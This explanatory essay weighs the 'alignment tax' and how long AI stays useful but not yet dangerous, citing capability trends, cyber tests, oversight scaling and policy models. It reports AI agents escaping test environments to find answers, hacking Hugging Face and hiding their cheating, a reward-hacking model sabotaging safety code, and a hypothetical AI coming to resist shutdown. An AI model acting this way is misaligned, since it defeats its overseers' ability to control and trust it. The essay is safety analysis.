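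"Unrelated" is an important qualification. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of both their tests of harmless knowledge because it overlaps too much with the dangerous material. This is a reasonable way to look for accidental damage, but it excludes the subject where the tax should be highest. Someone designing a vaccine might lose a great deal by using the filtered model, while a historian would lose nothing.

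When given a passage of dangerous information that contained the answer, the filtered models also did well on the same kind of question. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences held up against further training and a supplied passage used together.

For a company that keeps its model on its own computers, this weakness could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest putting sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access. The vaccine designer could then have an ability that the public lacks. This would reduce the tax by restricting who can use the knowledge, although the knowledge itself would still have both uses.

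Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried a related approach with a far more capable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

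The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is much better at hacking than the one it replaces. The cuts may have been too light, or the rest of the improvement could have come from training in programming and problem solving, which no filter for cyberattacks would catch. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in later training. So Moonshot probably did not remove knowledge at the earliest stage of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues did.

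Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding test of programming agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. So a model can be an excellent programmer after such cuts, but calculating the alignment tax would require the programming score of a version trained without the cuts.

The earlier Kimi K3 is better evidence that a model can be generally capable without being good at hacking. It did well on general tests but poorly at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because it had little relevant training data. Further training on the same base then removed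 most of that weakness.

### Why a low tax here may not carry over

Most of these experiments measured either how often a model refuses or what it knows. A refusal test can include trivial questions, and a safety score that covers them is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Huang and colleagues, for example, count a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful. Before safety training, the model reasoned at length and gave the right word. Afterwards, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

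Refusal is also easy to separate from ability, because a model can decline a task without becoming worse at it. A bank clerk who refuses to help with a fraud needs to recognise the fraud, but doesn't need to forget how accounts work. So a low tax on refusals is unsurprising, and it leaves open whether developers could remove the ability to do the refused tasks with little loss of usefulness.

Refusals mainly protect against people who misuse a system. An AI that tried to take control for its own reasons would not have to give itself the kind of request that safety training had taught it to refuse. A low score on a hacking test would not rule out trouble either. Constantin reports that Kimi K3, which solved only a third of Moonshot's exploitation tasks, escaped a test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online.

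A takeover would probably require an AI to plan over long periods, understand people, find weaknesses in computer systems and adapt when something went wrong. Companies want AI agents to do all of these things. These skills are unlike the biological facts that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of training data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small share of documents teaches it. They found that it doesn't reliably prevent propensities, such as a tendency to produce abusive text or go along with harmful requests. Planning is neither a fact nor a propensity, but a model could learn it from novels, software projects, military history and cookery books, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

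This still doesn't show that the tax must be high. As with the drug-research assistant, developers may only need to weaken one ability that a takeover requires and the job doesn't. An AI that looks for security holes so that people can close them needs to be good at hacking, so developers would have to weaken something else. An AI that does alignment research may need to understand deception, computer security and how safeguards fail, which leaves few dangerous abilities it could do without. The middle region could therefore be wide for chemistry and narrow for the work that Carlsmith most wants AI to do.

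Developers can also try to change what a system is inclined to do without changing its abilities. A surgeon has the skill to kill a patient, but being trustworthy doesn't make the surgeon worse at operating. If developers can shape AI motives in this way, a very capable system might be trustworthy without becoming much less useful, even when every useful ability is also dangerous. But this would make Carlsmith's spicy zone safer without widening the middle region.

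Under Young's geometry, a low-tax solution of this kind could still fail to make a model safe. The calculation takes the safety direction as given, and Young says that choosing the right one is the harder problem. A direction that only made a model sound trustworthy could be at right angles to every capability. Its tax rate would then be zero, but moving the model along it would do nothing to prevent a takeover. The calculation also describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover the worst inputs, where Young expects the tax to be higher.

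## How suddenly danger arrives and how long a safe range would last

Carlsmith describes three ways the sweet spot could fail. In one, AI progress carries developers through it before they can use it, either because progress is fast or because it comes in large steps. Suppose the sweet spot is 3 units of capability wide and each new system is 1 unit more capable than the last. Developers will build about three systems inside it. If each new system is instead 4 units more capable, they have only a three in four chance of building even one, assuming they don't know where the sweet spot begins and can't aim for it.

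### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a very large step, a "sharp left turn" in which an AI suddenly becomes competent far outside the situations in its training. It masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without specific training in its most skilled feats. At the same time, its good behaviour turns out to be shallow and doesn't carry over to the new situations.

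His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish for descendants. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept the old desires and invented condoms. But their abilities carried over very well, and they reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

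Soares thinks the same difference will appear in AI because very different training tasks all teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards what its developers want. An AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, so better reasoning tends to undermine a trained habit of accepting shutdown. He imagines a team that trains its AI in games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it, and not to strip-mine the landscape. The training works, and the team decides that alignment was easy. After the left turn, the AI keeps its skills but no longer accepts being shut down.

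If this prediction is right, a jump in capability could take developers straight past the middle region. The failure of alignment would also remove every safeguard that depends on the AI's motives, lowering the danger threshold towards its level without them. That could close the region even if capability grew smoothly.

The case for a jump has less support than the case about motives. Soares relies on a single example, the human species. He mentions common replies, such as that natural selection is a clumsy designer or that humans pulled ahead only because they invented culture, but declines to argue further. He says an AI's good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, and admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a left turn,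 though he can't say beforehand which levels.

Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. He ends up mostly pessimistic, and he traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI acts by itself and how much people supervise it. If he is right about the source of the disagreement, the biology assistant that waits for approval is less at risk of a sharp left turn than an AI that works alone for months.

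### Small steps that may come quickly

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes much smaller steps. It relies on *approximate continuity*, the assumption that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce large jumps in general capability. Shah and colleagues concede that if a single step led from current chatbots to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. They say that AI progress has not looked that discontinuous so far.

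Continuity lets developers test their safety methods on each generation of AI and find mistaken assumptions as they come up. The methods also don't have to work on arbitrarily capable systems. Shah and colleagues prepare for the next several increases in scale and leave anything stronger for later. Their plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks and sets aside new risks from superintelligence.

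They make no assumption about speed, however. They think it is plausible that AI will automate research and that each improvement will then bring the next one sooner. Suppose each new generation of AI requires the same amount of research. If people need a year to do it and AI researchers need a month, the step between generations is no larger, but developers have a twelfth of the time to study the result. They could build several systems inside the middle region without having time to get much use from any of them.

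The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, also expects continuous progress but is less reassured by it. He expects no period in which an expert AI scientist exists but powerful agents are not yet in wide use, because AI abilities are uneven, industries adopt AI at different speeds, and many companies in many countries are building it. People may recognise the arrival of AGI only afterwards, as they do with the start of a recession. There might never be a time when all the systems in use are in the middle region, though an individual system could be.

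Using AI for safety first and for everything else later would require a gap that won't exist, so Barak advises developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety at all times.

### Evidence for sudden change

In November 2025 Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported an abrupt change in a model's behaviour during training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process where such cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to do much worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation but left it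 misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent.

This resembles Soares's imaginary team, whose tests looked fine but gave them little information. But the trigger was rewarded cheating, not a leap in general ability, and the researchers had picked tasks they knew to be exploitable. They also found a simple remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The experiment suggests that the danger threshold can drop quickly without any jump in capability, and that developers who notice the cause can sometimes reverse most of the drop.

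A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed a jump in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

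The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what the public versions would do against a defended company.

They also come from a pass-or-fail test, which can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, all of which must succeed. An AI that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 19% of attacks, and at 99% it completes 72%. EA Crux Project's *Sharp Left Turn* cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued more generally in 2023 that abilities may appear sudden because of how researchers measure them.

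An easier network that AISI tested earlier in 2026 has 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the success rate went from zero to 30%. The average number of steps completed rose less sharply, from 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 22 for Mythos Preview.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other tests of hacking ability, which give more graded results than Zero Energy.

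| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Except at the elite level, the newer model scores 2 to 4.5 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had a fair amount of the ability that it seemed to lack completely on Zero Energy.

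A pass-or-fail result can still be the right measure of danger. Breaking into a company's network can take many steps, and the company is harmed mainly when an attacker completes them all. So smooth growth in ability can produce a sudden rise in harm, and developers who want a warning have to track partial progress.

### Evidence for gradual change

The best-known evidence of steady progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR found that steady doubling fit its results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than linear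 growth did, and it saw no sign of a slowdown.

METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025. Recent progress has been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than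 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Safety research needs this kind of judgement, while a program can check whether a hacking attempt worked. If AI keeps improving faster at tasks that are easy to check, it could become dangerous at cyberattacks before it becomes useful for alignment research. Cotton-Barratt predicts a peak in the safety tax because of the same imbalance. The imbalance also fits Barak's expectation, since companies had widely deployed coding agents well before any model could design a useful evaluation.

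People's ability to oversee AI may decline gradually too. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and rate both on the Elo scale that chess players use. On that scale, a player rated *G* points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*G*/400))

The weaker player's chance of winning falls from 50% when the players are equal to 36% at a rating gap of 100 points, 24% at 200 and 9% at 400. Skill at an oversight game doesn't always rise with general ability, because a very weak player can't play at all and a very strong one has nothing left to learn. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a separate curve for each of four games.

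They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability if trusted models could check stronger ones in a chain. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for a debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game about finding hidden enemies), 10.0% for spotting deliberate flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fell as the gap widened.

None of these curves drops suddenly, but an overseer who succeeds one time in ten offers little protection. The protection *g* in the width formula will shrink as AI becomes more capable, unless its overseers improve as well. Unlike the games, which have a known winner, safety research can also contain mistakes that go unnoticed.

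### Turning width into time

If one unit of capability is one doubling of task length, then

duration = width × doubling time

A width of 3, which is an invented number, means tasks at the danger threshold are eight times as long as tasks at the usefulness threshold. At four months per doubling, AI would cross that range in a year. At 129 days per doubling, it would take 387 days, or nearly 13 months, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 16 months.

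AISI makes similar estimates for cybersecurity alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute lowered its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026, and that newer models have surpassed earlier projections.

| Estimate | Doubling time | A width of 3 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 21 months |
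| METR, models since 2023 | 129 days | 13 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 months |

A government that had relied on AISI's first estimate would have had ten months less than it expected once the institute revised that estimate, even though no model had suddenly become much more capable.

METR's doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The time horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress. If developers measured both thresholds with the same tasks, the error would shift both and leave the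 width of the safe range unchanged. But if they defined the danger threshold by real work, such as projects that take an expert a month, they could be wrong by about five months about when AI will reach it.

Doublings also aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling. This helps the calculation for current systems, whose time horizons are far above 30 minutes.

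The data on the longest tasks are poor, though. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert adds that when METR reviewed the AI runs on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate.

The two thresholds may also require different levels of reliability. A research assistant might be useful only if it succeeds 80% of the time, while an attacker who can keep trying may be satisfied with 50%. If an AI's 50% time horizon is four times as long as its 80% horizon, it becomes dangerous two doublings earlier than a calculation using 80% for both thresholds would suggest, which removes 258 of the safe range's 387 days.

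A faster pace would shorten the range further. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of this acceleration but found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative. If the doubling time also fell by a factor of 1.9, from 129 days to 68, a width of 3 would last less than seven months. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's benchmark isn't METR's, and the 129-day figure may already include some of the speed-up.

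### Making the range last longer

People can make the safe range last longer by slowing development or by widening the range. At half the speed, each doubling takes 258 days, so a range 3 units wide lasts 774 days. Safeguards that raise the danger threshold by 1 unit and reduce capability by 0.2 units widen the range to 3.8 units, which adds 103 days at the current pace and 206 at half speed. Slowdowns and safeguards therefore make each other more valuable.

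But a safeguard helps only after people install it. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for verifying computer files. Researchers knew of weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. If a new safeguard took two years to spread, a safe range lasting 13 months would end before most developers had it.

Carlsmith distinguishes what one developer can do about speed from what many can do together. A developer with a six-month lead can "burn" it by spending those months on safety without falling behind. This extends the safe period by at most six months, because the period ends for everyone once a rival crosses the danger threshold. A developer can also drop out of the race and publish its safety research, but the others keep going.

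A longer delay would require governments to restrain their own companies and each other. Computing power is the easiest thing to control, since only a few firms make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith guesses that with such controls, a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years.

Better algorithms would gradually defeat such a limit. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up, and one with a hundredth would need about 53 months. At the fast end of the interval, these times fall to 17 and 33 months. The coalition could tighten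 its limit to offset this progress, but at the central rate it would have to halve the permitted computing power every 8 months. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers less computing power for experiments, while AI that does research could speed it up.

If the pause began while AI was still in the middle region and held for 27 months, it would stretch a 13-month range to more than three years. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a delay would be the most valuable for alignment research.

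Waiting also has risks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects this to be quite easy for some years but perhaps not for decades. The calculation leaves out political dangers that worry Carlsmith more, such as a single international project gaining too much power or democracies losing their lead to authoritarian states.

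Whether rivals would agree to slow down depends on what they believe about the danger. In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country may well prefer to hold back as well. Both racing and mutual restraint could be stable, and a government that assumes its rival will race may bring about the race it expects. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would race whatever its rival did.

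## Who decides what counts as useful enough

Competitors also affect how capable an AI system must be before anyone wants it. Suppose a company's research assistant can't cause a catastrophe as long as its capability stays below 11, and customers will accept an assistant up to 2 points weaker than the best one on sale. If the best one is at 12, the usefulness threshold is 10 and the middle region runs from 10 to 11. If a competitor with fewer safeguards then releases an assistant at 14, the usefulness threshold rises to 12, above the danger threshold, and the middle region disappears, even though the company's own technology hasn't changed. The region would reappear if a regulator took the competitor's product off the market.

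Some jobs don't depend on rivals in this way. A laboratory looking for a particular drug needs an assistant good enough to find it, however good other assistants are. But a company selling assistants has to worry about how good its competitors' assistants are, and a government that expects to face an opponent's AI has to worry about how good that AI is.

### Why limits tend to loosen

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a bounded design in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. He distinguished a *tool*, such as Google Maps, from an *agent*. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but it doesn't drive the car and has no reason to trick the driver into accepting a route.

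Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Each first calculates which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he expected they could run even a very advanced AI as a tool. He thought such a tool would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful, perhaps useful enough at AI safety research to make earlier theoretical work unnecessary.

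In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because they are faster. When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts take a larger share of the total time. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision in a trading program, improving the program can't make the whole process more than twice as fast.

The same arithmetic can make the alignment tax of a fixed limit rise as AI improves. Suppose a person always spends 10 minutes reviewing an assistant's work.

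| Assistant's working time | Review time | Extra time caused by review |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 11% |
| 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 111% |
| 0.9 minutes | 10 minutes | 1,111% |

The reviewer does the same work in each row, but a company that accepted the review in the first row may well drop it by the third.

People may also stop contributing much to an AI's work. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided who won, and some were as trivial as a misclick. A person who approves nearly everything, as Claude Code's users did, adds delay but not much safety.

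Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard problem. It can also do anything a tool can do by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument is only about performance. An agent that could restrict itself to giving advice is less safe than a tool that can do nothing else.

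AI companies have since behaved much as Gwern predicted because, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, users want agents. But Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. His argument shows that developers will face constant pressure to loosen the limits, but not that they will always give in.

### What a developer will give up

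In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris assumes that a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, which he calls the *safety budget*. People can push for more safety in two ways. Better safety techniques move the frontier between safety and usefulness outwards, so the same sacrifice gives more safety. A larger budget moves the developer along the frontier towards safety. At the extreme, the developer might decide not to train or release a model at all.

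The model fits a developer who takes the danger seriously but has to hurry, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and the developer thinks it would be disastrous if the rival caught up. It also fits some developers who care less about the danger but will make concessions to people who care more. For example, valued employees might threaten to quit and choose which safety measures they want in return for staying. In both cases, someone who understands the risk picks the measures that reduce it most for the time and resources they take.

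In the model, the developer in a hurry can end up spending more on safety if it becomes more powerful, because each further gain in capability then matters less to it. Shlegeris thinks the effect is weaker than it sounds, since advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking.

The model stops working when the pressure comes from outside parties with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then tries to satisfy those people while giving up as little usefulness as possible. Suppose it will give up 10% of its AI's usefulness. A monitor for its internal agents takes 6% and lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and stricter access controls take 4% and lower it by 2. Together they use the full 10% and lower the risk by 5 points. If public anger instead makes the company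 use 8% on a filter for offensive jokes, the remaining 2% isn't enough for either measure. More public anger might only improve the filter, without lowering the risk of catastrophe.

A government could avoid this problem by capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover and letting each company find the cheapest way to stay below the cap. Shlegeris doubts this will happen. He expects companies to impose a risk of around 10 or 20% a year, and governments that agreed with him would do something much more drastic than argue over which of those numbers to allow. If a company does convince regulators that its risk is below some official limit, he will almost certainly distrust the assessment rather than the limit.

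When outsiders set the demands, Shlegeris would therefore judge a safety measure by how hard it is to get a company to adopt it. That depends partly on how much usefulness is lost, but also on whether people can understand the measure, check that the company is using it and find allies who like it. He also favours measures that still work when the company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed. He expects both situations to arise in AI development and thinks the one with outside parties may well be more important.

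### Rivals who divide their computing power

Competition can determine how large the safety budget is. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who each buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how much extra computing power helps, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is expressed as odds, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance that the developer doesn't cause a disaster.

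A developer's chance of winning the race is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a fixed prize. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost.

Only relative performance matters for winning. If two equal developers both double their performance, each still has a 50% chance of winning. But if θ is positive, both now need more computing power to stay as safe as they were.

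Cheaper computing power lets developers do more safety work and more performance work, so its effect on safety could go either way. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that it makes a disaster more likely if and only if

θ > α/β

To see why, suppose a developer doubles both kinds of spending, which multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the doubling raises that chance to 91.5% when θ is 0.5 but lowers it to 88.3% when θ is 1.5. The developer could prevent the fall by moving computing power from performance to safety, but it would then be less likely to win.

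Making chips more expensive would therefore reduce the danger if safety quickly gets harder as AI improves, but increase it if safety keeps up easily. Nobody knows the value of θ for very powerful AI, and Cotton-Barratt's rising and falling curve for the safety tax suggests that θ might not stay constant.

A small subsidy to one developer can also make disaster more likely, even if that developer is the more careful one, because a rival that falls slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of avoiding disaster arbitrarily close to 100%, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning the race is fixed. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance after it had won.

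Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, so these results are well-tested patterns in the model, not theorems. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary, Jensen concludes that just changing the price of computing power isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

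In this model, safety competes only with performance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds a third use of computing power, serving customers. Gan's model has one laboratory, which starts with 50% of its computing power devoted to making AI more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. A regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers can lose. It also limits the delay to any advance in capability to 12 months, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory.

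Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Taking computing power from customers, especially early on, lowers this to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan built the scenario from judgements about risk, so the percentages aren't forecasts.

Whether customers or capability research should give up the chips depends partly on whether the research chips can serve customers once the research is finished. If they can, customers lose a lot when the research finishes late, so it is better to take the computing power from customers now. If the chips are badly suited to serving customers, delay matters less, and capability research should give up some too. How much usefulness is lost to safety therefore depends on whose use the regulator counts and over what period.

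### Paying only for the dangerous tasks

Rivals and buyers would matter less if a safe system cost almost the same as an unsafe one, which is the aim of Gooen's proposal in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* to reserve expensive treatment for the few most dangerous tasks. If a share *f* of tasks gets treatment that costs *k* times as much, the total cost rises by

*f* × (*k* − 1)

Treatment that costs ten times as much on 1% of tasks therefore raises the total by 0.01 × 9, or 9%.

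Some customers might pay for this even if no rule required it. Gooen expects that if someone sold much more reliable agents today at 100 times the usual price, people would use them for some of their most important work. But customers judge importance by how much a failure could hurt them, so a company has good reason to pay extra to protect its own database and much less to protect against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

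The 9% figure also depends on sorting the tasks perfectly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks are dangerous, and a sorting program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 dangerous tasks and 495 harmless ones. Giving all 585 the expensive treatment raises the total cost by about 53%, and 10 dangerous tasks still get through. Even at a 5% rate, false alarms account for most of the increase because harmless tasks are so much more common.

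A task can also become dangerous because of how an AI chooses to do it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find answers for an assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. A program that sorted tasks by their instructions could easily have missed the danger, because the assignment did not call for an attack on another company, although a careful company might have marked a safety exercise as needing extra protection.

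Gooen also suggests that a company could instead give dangerous powers only to a few trusted agents. It would then have to know which powers are dangerous, which is easier than predicting which assignments will go wrong. But this approach also requires the ordinary agents to stay within their limits, and the OpenAI agents did not. Gooen admits that risk might be spread too widely across tasks for the idea to work, though he doesn't expect this if developers make a decent effort.

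### A low tax or an enforceable one

Even a 9% tax may be more than a company will accept voluntarily. In 2021, Koen Holtman and Steven Byrnes argued about what lawmakers would need from a safety measure in that case. Byrnes had written that the lower the alignment tax, the better. Holtman replied that selfish developers will complain about any rule, however light. He thought lawmakers need a dial whose setting they can check from outside, so that they can punish anyone who turns it the wrong way, and that the burden on developers is secondary.

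Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to check the dial, and added this to his list of what would help. But he thought the size of the tax still mattered. More people will pay a 0.1% tax than an 80% tax, even when the law requires both. Evading a tax means hiring lawyers, risking fines and bad publicity, or moving somewhere with no such law, and people do so only when the tax is high enough. Byrnes also doubted that enforcement could be perfect, because someone could do the research in a basement or a secret military base, and billions of GPUs are already scattered around the world.

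A simple calculation shows how the two considerations combine. A developer that cares only about money will follow the rule if

tax < chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose the penalty is half the developer's revenue and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The developer will accept a tax of up to 5% of revenue. Inspectors would have to catch more than 18% of offenders to make the developer accept a 9% tax. Halving the tax helps as much as doubling the chance of getting caught, so whether Holtman's priority or Byrnes's is right depends on which improvement is easier to make.

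Holtman ended by saying that the two of them didn't fundamentally disagree, but still found the tax framing too one-dimensional. Opponents of a government policy often call it a tax while supporters call it enforcement, so "tax" may be the wrong word for people who want developers to use safety dials. Holtman also thought enforcement has its own unpleasant dial, and did not want to live in a society where nobody could ever escape it.

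### Drawing a line in law

Lawmakers can also forbid some systems outright. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is close to Carlsmith's test for leaving the sweet spot. Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

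The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, says the bill lists six such traits and that any one is enough for a system to be banned. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions.

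The sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research that leads to smarter AI. Reason points out that, by that description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Courts might read the traits more narrowly, but this is a reasonable reading of the words.

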